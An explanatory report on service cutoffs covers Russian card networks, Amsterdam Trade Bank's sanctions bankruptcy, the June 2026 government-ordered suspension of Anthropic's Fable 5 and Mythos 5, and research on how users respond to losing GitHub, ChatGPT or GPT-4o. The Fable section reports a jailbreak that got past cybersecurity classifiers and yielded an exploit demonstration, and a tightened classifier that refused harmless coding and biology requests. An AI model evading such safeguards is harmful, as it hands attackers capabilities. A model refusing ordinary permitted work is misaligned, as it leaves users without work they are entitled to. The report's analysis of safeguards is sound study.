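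On 5 March 2022, Visa and Mastercard announced that they were suspending all operations in Russia, and they did so within days. Sanctions already obliged them to block particular banks, but no law required them to leave the country. The cutoff was far bigger than the one in 2014, yet most cardholders inside Russia barely noticed. Mir is only part of the explanation, because three quarters of card payments were still on other brands, mostly Visa and Mastercard. Those cards also kept working inside Russia, because NSPK had been processing their domestic transactions since 2015 and continued to do so after the suspension. Banks went on accepting the cards after their printed expiry dates.

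The cutoff was much harder on Russians who were abroad that week. Visa and Mastercard cards from Russian banks stopped working outside the country and on foreign websites, and visitors to Russia could not use their foreign cards. Mir cards worked in only a handful of other countries, including Turkey, where many Russians were going on holiday or moving. In September 2022, the US Treasury warned that foreign banks making new agreements with NSPK risked helping Russia evade sanctions, and within two weeks five Turkish banks had stopped taking Mir cards. In February 2024, the United States sanctioned NSPK itself. Mir's share of payments within Russia kept rising, to more than half.

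### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) had no such preparation. It had held a Dutch banking licence since 1994, had mainly financed shipping and commodities, and was becoming an online lender to small businesses. Alfa-Bank, Russia's largest private bank, owned about 78% of it. After the invasion, the EU sanctioned several of the people behind Alfa-Bank but neither Alfa-Bank nor ATB. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), the Dutch finance minister explains that ATB had taken steps to keep its sanctioned owners from receiving money or influencing the bank. Under EU law, ATB could stay open and European companies could keep doing business with it.

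Britain sanctioned Alfa-Bank on 24 March 2022, and the sanctions also applied to its subsidiary, Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB). The United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April. Each government allowed a wind-down period of 30 days. ATB planned to use the time to close its banking business in an orderly way, but it depended on British and American companies for most of the systems and services it needed to do so. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank to the minister, reports that suppliers and employees left or gave notice. ATB could not find any replacement supplier that was able and willing to take over at short notice.

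GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, which draws on the bankruptcy trustees' first report, says that Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked ATB's accounts. A technology company withdrew ATB's connection to SEPA, the network for ordinary euro transfers. Microsoft shut off the bank's email, and Amazon gave notice that it would end its cloud storage. Negotiations with a buyer for the bank collapsed on the evening of 21 April. ATB filed for bankruptcy the next day, two days before the British wind-down period ended and two weeks before the American one did.

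Microsoft cut off ATB's systems eight days before the bankruptcy, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a note by the Dutch law firm VBK. Computable reported that the trustees thought Microsoft could have waited until early May. A wind-down period allows a supplier to keep providing service but doesn't require it to, and a supplier that expects to leave in three weeks anyway gains little by taking the risk of staying.

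The minister attributed ATB's failure mainly to the loss of operational control that followed from the EU, British and US sanctions together. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, wrote that the bank failed when Microsoft and Amazon sealed off its cloud systems, but this overstates the technology companies' part, and Amazon had only given notice. In its bankruptcy petition, ATB also complained that several of the largest Dutch banks were refusing to carry out its payment orders. For a savings bank, this was probably worse than losing email. Each saver had linked the ATB account to a current account at another bank, so when those other banks stopped accepting transfers from ATB, savers could not get their money out, although ATB had it. These Dutch and German banks did so even though the EU had not sanctioned ATB.

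ATB had not run out of money. Its assets had fallen from €1.4 billion at the start of the war to about €954 million, partly because worried customers withdrew their savings. But one of the trustees, Job van Hooff, called it "quite solvent and liquid" in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* (2022). Sebastiaan Bennink, a Dutch sanctions lawyer, told GTR that ATB was the first Dutch bank bankrupted by sanctions rather than insolvency. He added that losing a small lender with 93 employees in the Netherlands would not hurt the Russian government much.

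### The fight over the records

The trustees had to find out what ATB owned, sell it and pay the bank's creditors, and for that they needed the bank's records. Many of the contracts, spreadsheets and board minutes were on Microsoft's servers, along with all the email. Dutch law requires anyone holding a bankrupt company's records to hand them over to the trustees. The trustees set up a separate foundation as an intermediary, so that suppliers would not be dealing directly with the sanctioned bank. Amazon accepted this arrangement and agreed to release 44 terabytes of data.

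Microsoft refused. It regarded the foundation as an obvious attempt to get around the sanctions, and said the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exemption. The trustees' lawyer expected that to take at least six months, so the trustees went to court in Amsterdam instead and won on 3 May. The judge gave Microsoft 48 hours to provide access and forbade it to delete anything. It would owe €10 million for each day of delay and for each deletion, up to €100 million in total. He thought it unlikely that helping court-appointed trustees would expose the company to any serious penalty, and he criticised it for concealing which of its subsidiaries they needed to sue.

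VBK suggests that Microsoft may have wanted to lose, because it could then show a court order backed by the threat of a €100 million penalty if a regulator in Washington later asked why it had served a sanctioned bank. In *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, the insolvency scholar Wessels (2023) argues that the judge may have given too much weight to the savers, since the deposit guarantee would protect them whether or not the trustees got the emails quickly. He would like the EU to decide by law how sanctions and bankruptcy fit together, so that one judge does not have to improvise an answer in a week or two.

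### The savers' fallback

Wessels is right that the savers were well protected. ATB had about 23,250 active account holders, roughly three quarters of them in the Netherlands and nearly all the rest in Germany. Their guaranteed deposits totalled €673 million. They could claim their money on 28 April, the third working day after the bankruptcy, and the first of them received it that day. Within a month the deposit guarantee scheme had paid out 95% of the total, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024). By January 2024 it had recovered the full payout from ATB's own assets, which is strong evidence that the bank was solvent. Customers with balances above the €100,000 limit fared less well at first. They and other uninsured depositors had to claim about €35 million from the trustees.

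The payout was quick because the Netherlands had prepared for it. The central bank had used the deposit guarantee for two failed banks, Icesave and DSB, in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and a stricter European directive followed in 2014. By 2022, every Dutch bank had to keep an up-to-date customer file in a standard format, and the central bank had software to read it. Banks had also been paying into a fund since 2016, and €700 million of it was available within a day. Customers who didn't fit the standard process, such as Germans without a Dutch digital identity, had to fill in forms.

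The bankruptcy destroyed the bank but did most of its savers little harm, because they had a fallback built after an earlier crisis and already tested. The bank, by contrast, had at most 30 days to replace its payment links, software and email.

### When a substitute helps

More time might not have saved ATB. It was in Amsterdam and needed other European banks to accept its payments, and those banks feared the same American penalties as the suppliers that had left. Nayara, the Indian refiner that lost its Microsoft email in 2025, found a new provider within days because EU sanctions did not bind an Indian company. A fallback is of little use if the law or threat behind the cutoff also applies to it. This also explains why Russia's substitutes worked better at home than abroad. NSPK needed only Russian banks and shops, which had to obey the Russian government. A Mir card in Antalya needed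 a Turkish bank, and a letter from the US Treasury was enough to make that bank stop accepting it.

A first cutoff can make a second much less effective by prompting the target to build a substitute. The 2014 cutoff by Visa and Mastercard affected only a few Russian banks and did the government no lasting harm, but it persuaded the government to spend money on a payment processor and then to make its own employees take a card they didn't want. Without that preparation, people in Russia could not have paid by card in their own supermarkets when Visa and Mastercard left the country, and fixing this would have taken months or years. Even a threat can prompt a country to build a substitute, as Russia did with SPFS, its alternative to SWIFT, though it could not order foreign banks to join.

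Whoever makes a small or brief cutoff should expect the target to use the time afterwards to prepare. Russia had eight years between the first card cutoff and the second, and within a year of the first it had a law, a company and a deadline for moving card processing into the country. This does not by itself show that a government should save its cutoffs for one large one. The sanctions of 2014 had purposes of their own, and Russia might eventually have built a national card system anyway, as China and India had.

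## The June 2026 worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone that Friday night, after an order from the US government. It restored the model 19 days later, on 1 July. The case shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model and what it may have to accept to restore it. It shows much less about the harm a withdrawal can do, because Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and kept access to the company's older models throughout, whereas Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara had relied on their software for years.

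### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Their predecessor, Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws in software that in April Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies and research partners, through Project Glasswing. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said the preview had helped it fix hundreds of flaws, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. In June, Anthropic gave roughly 50 vetted Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity and biology safeguards lifted, The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards in place.

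Only those safeguards kept the public from using the hacking skills of Mythos 5. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the answer if it looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that someone who got slightly past such a cautious filter would still reach only harmless material. The company said at launch that probably no model can resist every jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and it kept customers' prompts and the replies for 30 days to look for misuse.

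### The argument over the bypass

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models, warned the government that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to The Decoder. On Friday, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the company refused, according to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

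The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model* paraphrases a public post in which David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, gave the government's reasons. He argued that because Fable is Mythos with guardrails, a guardrail failure would give advanced hacking ability to people who should never have it. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that Amodei had declined. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision." The White House described the export controls as a last resort after hours of persuasion.

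Anthropic's account of the day was different. A source at the company told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm Eastern time, given it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. On calls with officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic later supported this argument with tests in which several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. In its statement that Friday, Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process.

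Later reports mostly favour Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The Decoder reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

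But officials had to decide on Friday, when the claim that the bypass was narrow came mainly from the company selling the model. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report, says that officials had begun to doubt Anthropic's earlier assurances about the guardrails. Researchers had got past some of them within two days, and nobody could rule out that someone else would get further in the next two. Pausing a three-day-old model for a week would have done its users little harm. The stronger objection is to how officials handled it, because the order did not specify the security concern and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a problem.

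### From the letter to the shutdown

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order took effect immediately and placed both models under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer the models.

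Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, recorded the shutdown almost to the minute. He still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm Eastern time, so he ran a script that sent it "hi" about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57:59 pm. The next attempt failed at 9:59 pm, about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

Willison's log covers only one account, and other people may have lost access earlier. Amazon Web Services, which resells the models, posted a notice at 9:26 pm Eastern time, half an hour before Willison's direct connection failed. The notice said Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke both models "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic had shut the model down by 10 pm.

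Reports disagree about when officials set the 90-minute deadline. The Decoder says it came with the evening order, which would mean that Anthropic missed it by about three hours. Axios' source says it came during the 1 pm call, when officials were still asking for a voluntary withdrawal. The Axios version fits the rest of the timeline better, since Anthropic had openly refused that request.

The shutdown was very fast compared with earlier cutoffs. SWIFT gave Iran's banks two days in 2012, and Microsoft took about four days to cut off Nayara after the EU listed it. Disabling a model probably takes minutes, and Anthropic most likely spent much of the evening reading the letter, deciding whom it covered and telling resellers. For a safety withdrawal, though, the relevant time starts when someone finds the problem. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, and most of it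 was spent arguing about whether to act.

Willison's script received a 404 ("not found") error with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." and a link to Anthropic's statement. In Claude's own apps, new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Anthropic asked developers to switch their software to another Claude model.

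### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Slack and GitHub had relied on location data, which reveals little about citizenship. To check citizenship, Anthropic would have had to ask users for passports or immigration papers and get its resellers and the makers of other software to do the same, which it could not arrange on a Friday evening.

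Under a strict definition, this was overcompliance, because the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. It was unusual because Anthropic, unlike Adobe and GitHub, could not tell even roughly which accounts the restrictions covered. Christakis thinks switching the models off for everyone was probably the only way to obey the order.

The government also wanted a worldwide suspension, and Christakis points out that it first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans. He argues that officials turned to export controls because no other law would let them act that day. The president can use emergency economic powers only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes entirely or substantially from abroad, and those powers have a long-standing exception for "informational materials", which might cover a service that produces text. The Defense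 Production Act mainly lets the government direct what companies make and whom they supply first. No American agency has the power to recall AI software. On this reading, the order referred to foreigners because of the law officials had available, and European politicians were wrong to see it as a weapon aimed at them.

If Christakis is right, the order worked as a safety measure only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written. With a working nationality check, the company could have kept serving Americans, including any criminal who knew about the bypass, while an engineer defending a French hospital's network would have lost access. If providers got better at identifying their users, this kind of order would be less disruptive but also less useful against a dangerous model.

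### What customers lost

On the evening of the order, GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, and apologised for the disruption (GitHub, 2026). Copilot's other Claude models kept working. On Copilot's business plans, an administrator had to turn Fable 5 on before anyone could use it, and accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days, which Copilot's other Claude models did not require. Companies whose administrators had not enabled Fable 5 in the three days it was available lost nothing they had been using.

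Customers who had turned Fable 5 on could choose Opus 4.8 from the same menu. In GitHub's tests, Fable 5 did equivalent coding work in fewer steps than earlier Opus models, so these customers lost some speed and quality, but they kept their accounts, files and a capable assistant. In its statement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it, and far fewer people must have come to rely on it after three days.

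The Glasswing partners may have had more at stake. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the partners had no equal substitute for their defensive work. But even they had used this version for only three days.

If the order had covered every Claude model, customers would have had to switch to another company, with different prices, contracts and technical connections, and many would have had only a weekend to do it. The June case provides almost no evidence of how that would have gone.

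### How access came back

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick told the company in a letter that the talks had made "significant progress".

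Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic already had a short list of approved organisations that the government could review. The government could not review Fable 5's users this way, so it had to be satisfied with that model's safeguards instead. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

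The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's website, apps and developer platform. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful test on Amazon's cloud that same day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access for customers of all three clouds followed soon after.

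Anthropic's notices rule out three other reported dates for Fable 5's return. Some websites gave 18 or 19 June, and TheNote's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* gave 5 July.

Anthropic took only a day to restore service once the controls were lifted. The delay before that was legal and political. GitHub's users in Iran had waited more than 17 months for the same kind of permission.

### A stricter filter and new commitments

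Fable 5 was more restrictive when it returned than when Anthropic withdrew it. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

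Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users soon complained that the model had got worse, saying that coding tasks were more restricted and that it refused even basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would spend the following weeks making the classifier better at telling misuse from legitimate work. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything the bypass exposed, the fix restricted these users' work while making them very little safer.

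Some subscribers also objected to a limit on how much they could use Fable 5 before paying extra. This is weaker evidence of the suspension's effects, because the model was expensive and Anthropic might have set a limit anyway. The company later extended subscribers' full access until 12 July.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any new model that advances the state of the art in areas that matter for national security, along with its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share reports on misuse with it before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

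No statute required any of these promises, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Lutnick nevertheless wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In practice, the suspension gave officials the power to approve a commercial model, at least for those 19 days.

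Another proposal was a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The industry had no such scale, so Amazon and the government could be alarmed by a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and that disagreement had started the dispute. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might have shortened Friday's argument, although officials who distrusted Anthropic's assurances might also have distrusted its scores.

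### What it cost Anthropic

The suspension slowed Anthropic's growth but seems to have done little lasting damage to its revenue. Hammond (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the government's action, and then recovered. Anthropic told shareholders that its annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can exaggerate what a fast-growing company actually earns.

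No published revenue figure for June alone is available, but a rough calculation suggests that revenue dipped only slightly, if at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* gives preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion for April, May and June together. If May brought in about $3.9 billion, an annualised $47 billion, and April no more than that, June must have brought in at least $3.7 billion. That is plausible, because customers who switched to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

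Demand for Fable 5 stayed modest after it returned. In August it accounted for only about 11% of what 70,000 companies spent on Anthropic's tools, according to the payments company Ramp. The suspension may have discouraged some companies, but the analysts and investors Hammond spoke to mainly blamed the price and said older models were good enough for most work. They considered political uncertainty a secondary factor. Ramp's chief economist also blamed data retention rules. Hammond writes that the Trump administration imposed these rules, but Anthropic had required retention since the launch, before the order.

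The suspension also came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected any delay to come from regulators examining this new kind of risk more than from customers leaving.

Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the registration document for the share sale, became public on 26 October. Reuters had already seen the prospectus and reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) that Anthropic described the June suspension in it and told investors that similar actions could happen again. The company warned that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the eventual outcome. It also warned of possible "material revenue losses", but from the president's February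 order to federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk.

Investors have some reason to take the warning about a repeat seriously. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* found no public evidence that Anthropic had built a nationality check that would let it block some users from a model and keep serving the rest. Without one, another order with immediate effect would probably force Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone again.

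## How individual users respond to losing a service

A person who loses a service can look for a way around the block, stop the work that depended on it, come back when access returns, or protest until the provider gives in. Researchers studied these responses after GitHub restricted users in Iran, after Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, and after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025.

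### Working around the block

In *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024) collected 156,493 GitHub profiles from four places under sanctions (Iran, Syria, Cuba and Crimea) and four for comparison (Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong). They used the location listed on each profile and recorded each user's yearly contributions. To study the restrictions of July 2019 to January 2021 more closely, they selected 5,743 developers in Iran who had joined GitHub by the end of 2019.

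Of these developers, 3,748, or about 65%, made at least one contribution during the restrictions and another afterwards. Fan and colleagues say these developers found a way around the sanctions, but the researchers don't know how. Many probably didn't need to, because GitHub had left public repositories open for personal use. A developer who lost all her private code but corrected one line in a public project in 2020 would still be among the 3,748. Contributions from Iran grew in 2020, but so did those from the other seven places.

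The evidence of people getting around a block is clearer in Italy, where OpenAI cut off ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. Users there could still reach it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian search data with an estimate of search activity without the ban. On the first working day, VPN searches were 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point scale. The difference faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Over the working week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from.

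Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so the block was probably more effective in offices than in homes.

Programmers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, which kept working throughout and at the time suggested code as they typed. In their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) say that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were available too. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Beyond Code*, since Google did not launch Bard in the EU until July 2023 and Anthropic did not launch Claude in Europe until May 2024. If they are right, Italian programmers needed a VPN to use a leading chatbot.

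### Stopping, or getting less done

The other large group in the GitHub study, 1,947 developers in Iran (34%), stopped contributing during the restrictions. GitHub's records don't show how much work they lost, because a developer who moved her projects to another host or kept coding on her own laptop would look the same as one who had given up programming.

Economists have measured lost work in Italy more directly by comparing programmers there with programmers in nearby countries. If Italian output fell by 10% in a week when French output fell by 4%, they would attribute the difference to the ban. Three papers have applied this method to GitHub data, with conflicting results.

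Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first while the ban was still in force. Using data on about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, they reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to download. A developer's chance of publishing one on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The main results contain sixteen such comparisons, and only the drop in releases was significant, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

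Their 2024 paper replaced that one. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and uses data from the four working days, Monday to Thursday, before and after the ban. This time, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on output overall or among experienced developers, although Italians closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests filed on a project). Less experienced developers, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the ban began, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed.

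The economists suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners bad code that they couldn't recognise as bad. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The rise in output becomes much less certain once they correct for having tested many outcomes, but the rise in accepted changes remains after that correction.

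Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from two months before the ban to a month after it. They counted the repositories each user created, the code changes they saved and the changes they proposed to projects. Italian users' output fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ban and by 6.4% over its full four weeks. Output fell most among the newest quarter of users, by 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

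Bonabi and colleagues argue that the results disagree because four days are too few to capture the effects on software projects that develop over weeks. That can't be the main reason, because their own first-week estimate covers almost the same days as the 2024 paper and shows an even larger fall than their whole-month estimate.

How the researchers measured output may matter more. The 2024 paper mainly measures whether a user did anything on a given day, so a programmer who saved three changes instead of five would show no decline. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead. The papers also use different comparison countries, and one defines inexperienced users as the newer half of accounts while the other uses the newest quarter. None of this obviously explains why beginners would get more done in one dataset and much less in the other. The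 safest reading is that average output fell by somewhere between nothing and about a tenth, and that the effect on beginners is unsettled.

The effect on people who relied on ChatGPT could have been much larger than the average. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so their averages include programmers who had never opened it and others who kept using it through a VPN. If a third of Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT and all of them lost access, a 6.4% fall in the average would mean a fall of about 19% for those users.

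All three papers also describe the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and mostly answered questions or wrote short pieces of code that people pasted into their programs. Models have improved so much since then that these estimates are a poor guide to what programmers would lose today.

### Four days without a chatbot

In a more recent but very small study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The participants wrote at least five entries a day, whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

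The participants kept working, but they lowered their standards or put things off. A graduate student who normally used ChatGPT to correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect. An undergraduate gave up on organising information she would usually have given to a chatbot. An English teacher grew nervous when she saw how long it took to find materials. Several participants had forgotten how to get a useful answer from a search engine with only a few words, or found it too much effort.

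Participants also benefited. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had been avoiding for fear of being a nuisance, and two found people more helpful than the chatbot. Participants understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt the results were their own.

The participants had volunteered and knew when they would get their chatbots back, so it was sensible to postpone a task for four days. Postponing would make much less sense for someone who had lost access without warning and didn't know whether it would return. The study may also have missed the most dependent users. The undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

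### Coming back

The GitHub study seems encouraging about whether users return after a cutoff. Of the 1,947 developers in Iran who stopped contributing, about 96% came back after GitHub lifted the restrictions.

Fan and colleagues built their sample in a way that makes a high return rate almost inevitable. They wanted to study active users, so they removed everyone who had made no contributions in 2022, the year after the restrictions ended. They also left out people who had deleted their accounts or made them private. A developer who quit in 2019 and never came back would therefore normally be missing from the data.

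The study filtered its sample to developers who had contributed in 2022, so its return rate leaves out anyone who left GitHub for good in 2019. If 3,000 more developers in Iran had left for good that year, the true return rate would have been about 38%, but the study's figures would have been the same. Applied strictly, the filter should have produced a return rate of 100%. The reported rate was 4 percentage points lower, probably because the study counted activity differently at different stages.

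The same filter probably makes the estimate that 34% stopped too low, because it leaves out people who stopped permanently. The data still support a weaker finding, that at least 1,800 or so developers returned after long absences of up to 18 months, perhaps because so many of the projects they wanted to work on were still on GitHub.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023, after a four-week cutoff. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers' output returned to its earlier level over the following month. The newest users' output was still about 8% below its earlier level, but this difference could be due to chance.

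The study also found that Italian programmers spent more effort helping others after the ban than before it, with reviews of other people's code, new issues and discussions rising by 9.6%. It suggests that regaining ChatGPT freed up time for this. But programmers had the same tool before the ban, so it is hard to see why getting it back would leave them with more spare time than before. Some unrelated difference between Italy and the other countries that May is at least as likely an explanation. The figures also don't show how many people went back to ChatGPT, since GitHub records what programmers produce, not which chatbots they use.

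### Protesting until the provider gives in

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, presenting the change as an upgrade. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional older model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. One person who ran a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Other users had spent months learning how to phrase requests to it and building routines around its answers, and a more capable model did not make up for that lost effort.

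About twice as many posts, 27%, expressed a personal attachment. People wrote that they were grieving, that they had lost a friend, or that they wished they could have said goodbye. Some had given their chatbot a name and believed it existed only in that model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Users' options after a cutoff depend partly on whether they believe their companion can move to another service. Some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, according to earlier research by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. People who thought their companion was inseparable from GPT-4o couldn't do that, so they could only try to get OpenAI to reverse its decision. Lai found few posts about moving to another service.

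Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 28% talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Lai takes this as a sign that being denied a choice turned private disappointment into organised protest. The link is suggestive, but part of it may arise because complaining about a lost choice is already close to writing about rights.

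These percentages describe protesters and are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used a campaign hashtag, while hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Someone who switched to GPT-5 without minding had no reason to post. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also found expressions of attachment in 78% of Japanese posts about the removal but 38% of English ones.

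The return of GPT-4o was temporary. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which gives these dates, follows the campaign through 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, well after the protest that had succeeded, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

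Loud protest was therefore not enough by itself to keep the old model available permanently, though protest can delay a sudden removal. The two weeks' notice may have helped OpenAI, and so may the six months when users could try the newer models while keeping the old one. Wu notes that the company later acknowledged that some people had needed more time in August to move their existing work.

The campaigners whose posts Wu analyzed also showed little interest in substitutes. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, although developers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Hardly any asked for compensation. These percentages are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o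 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and has so far compared only part of its work with a human coder's.

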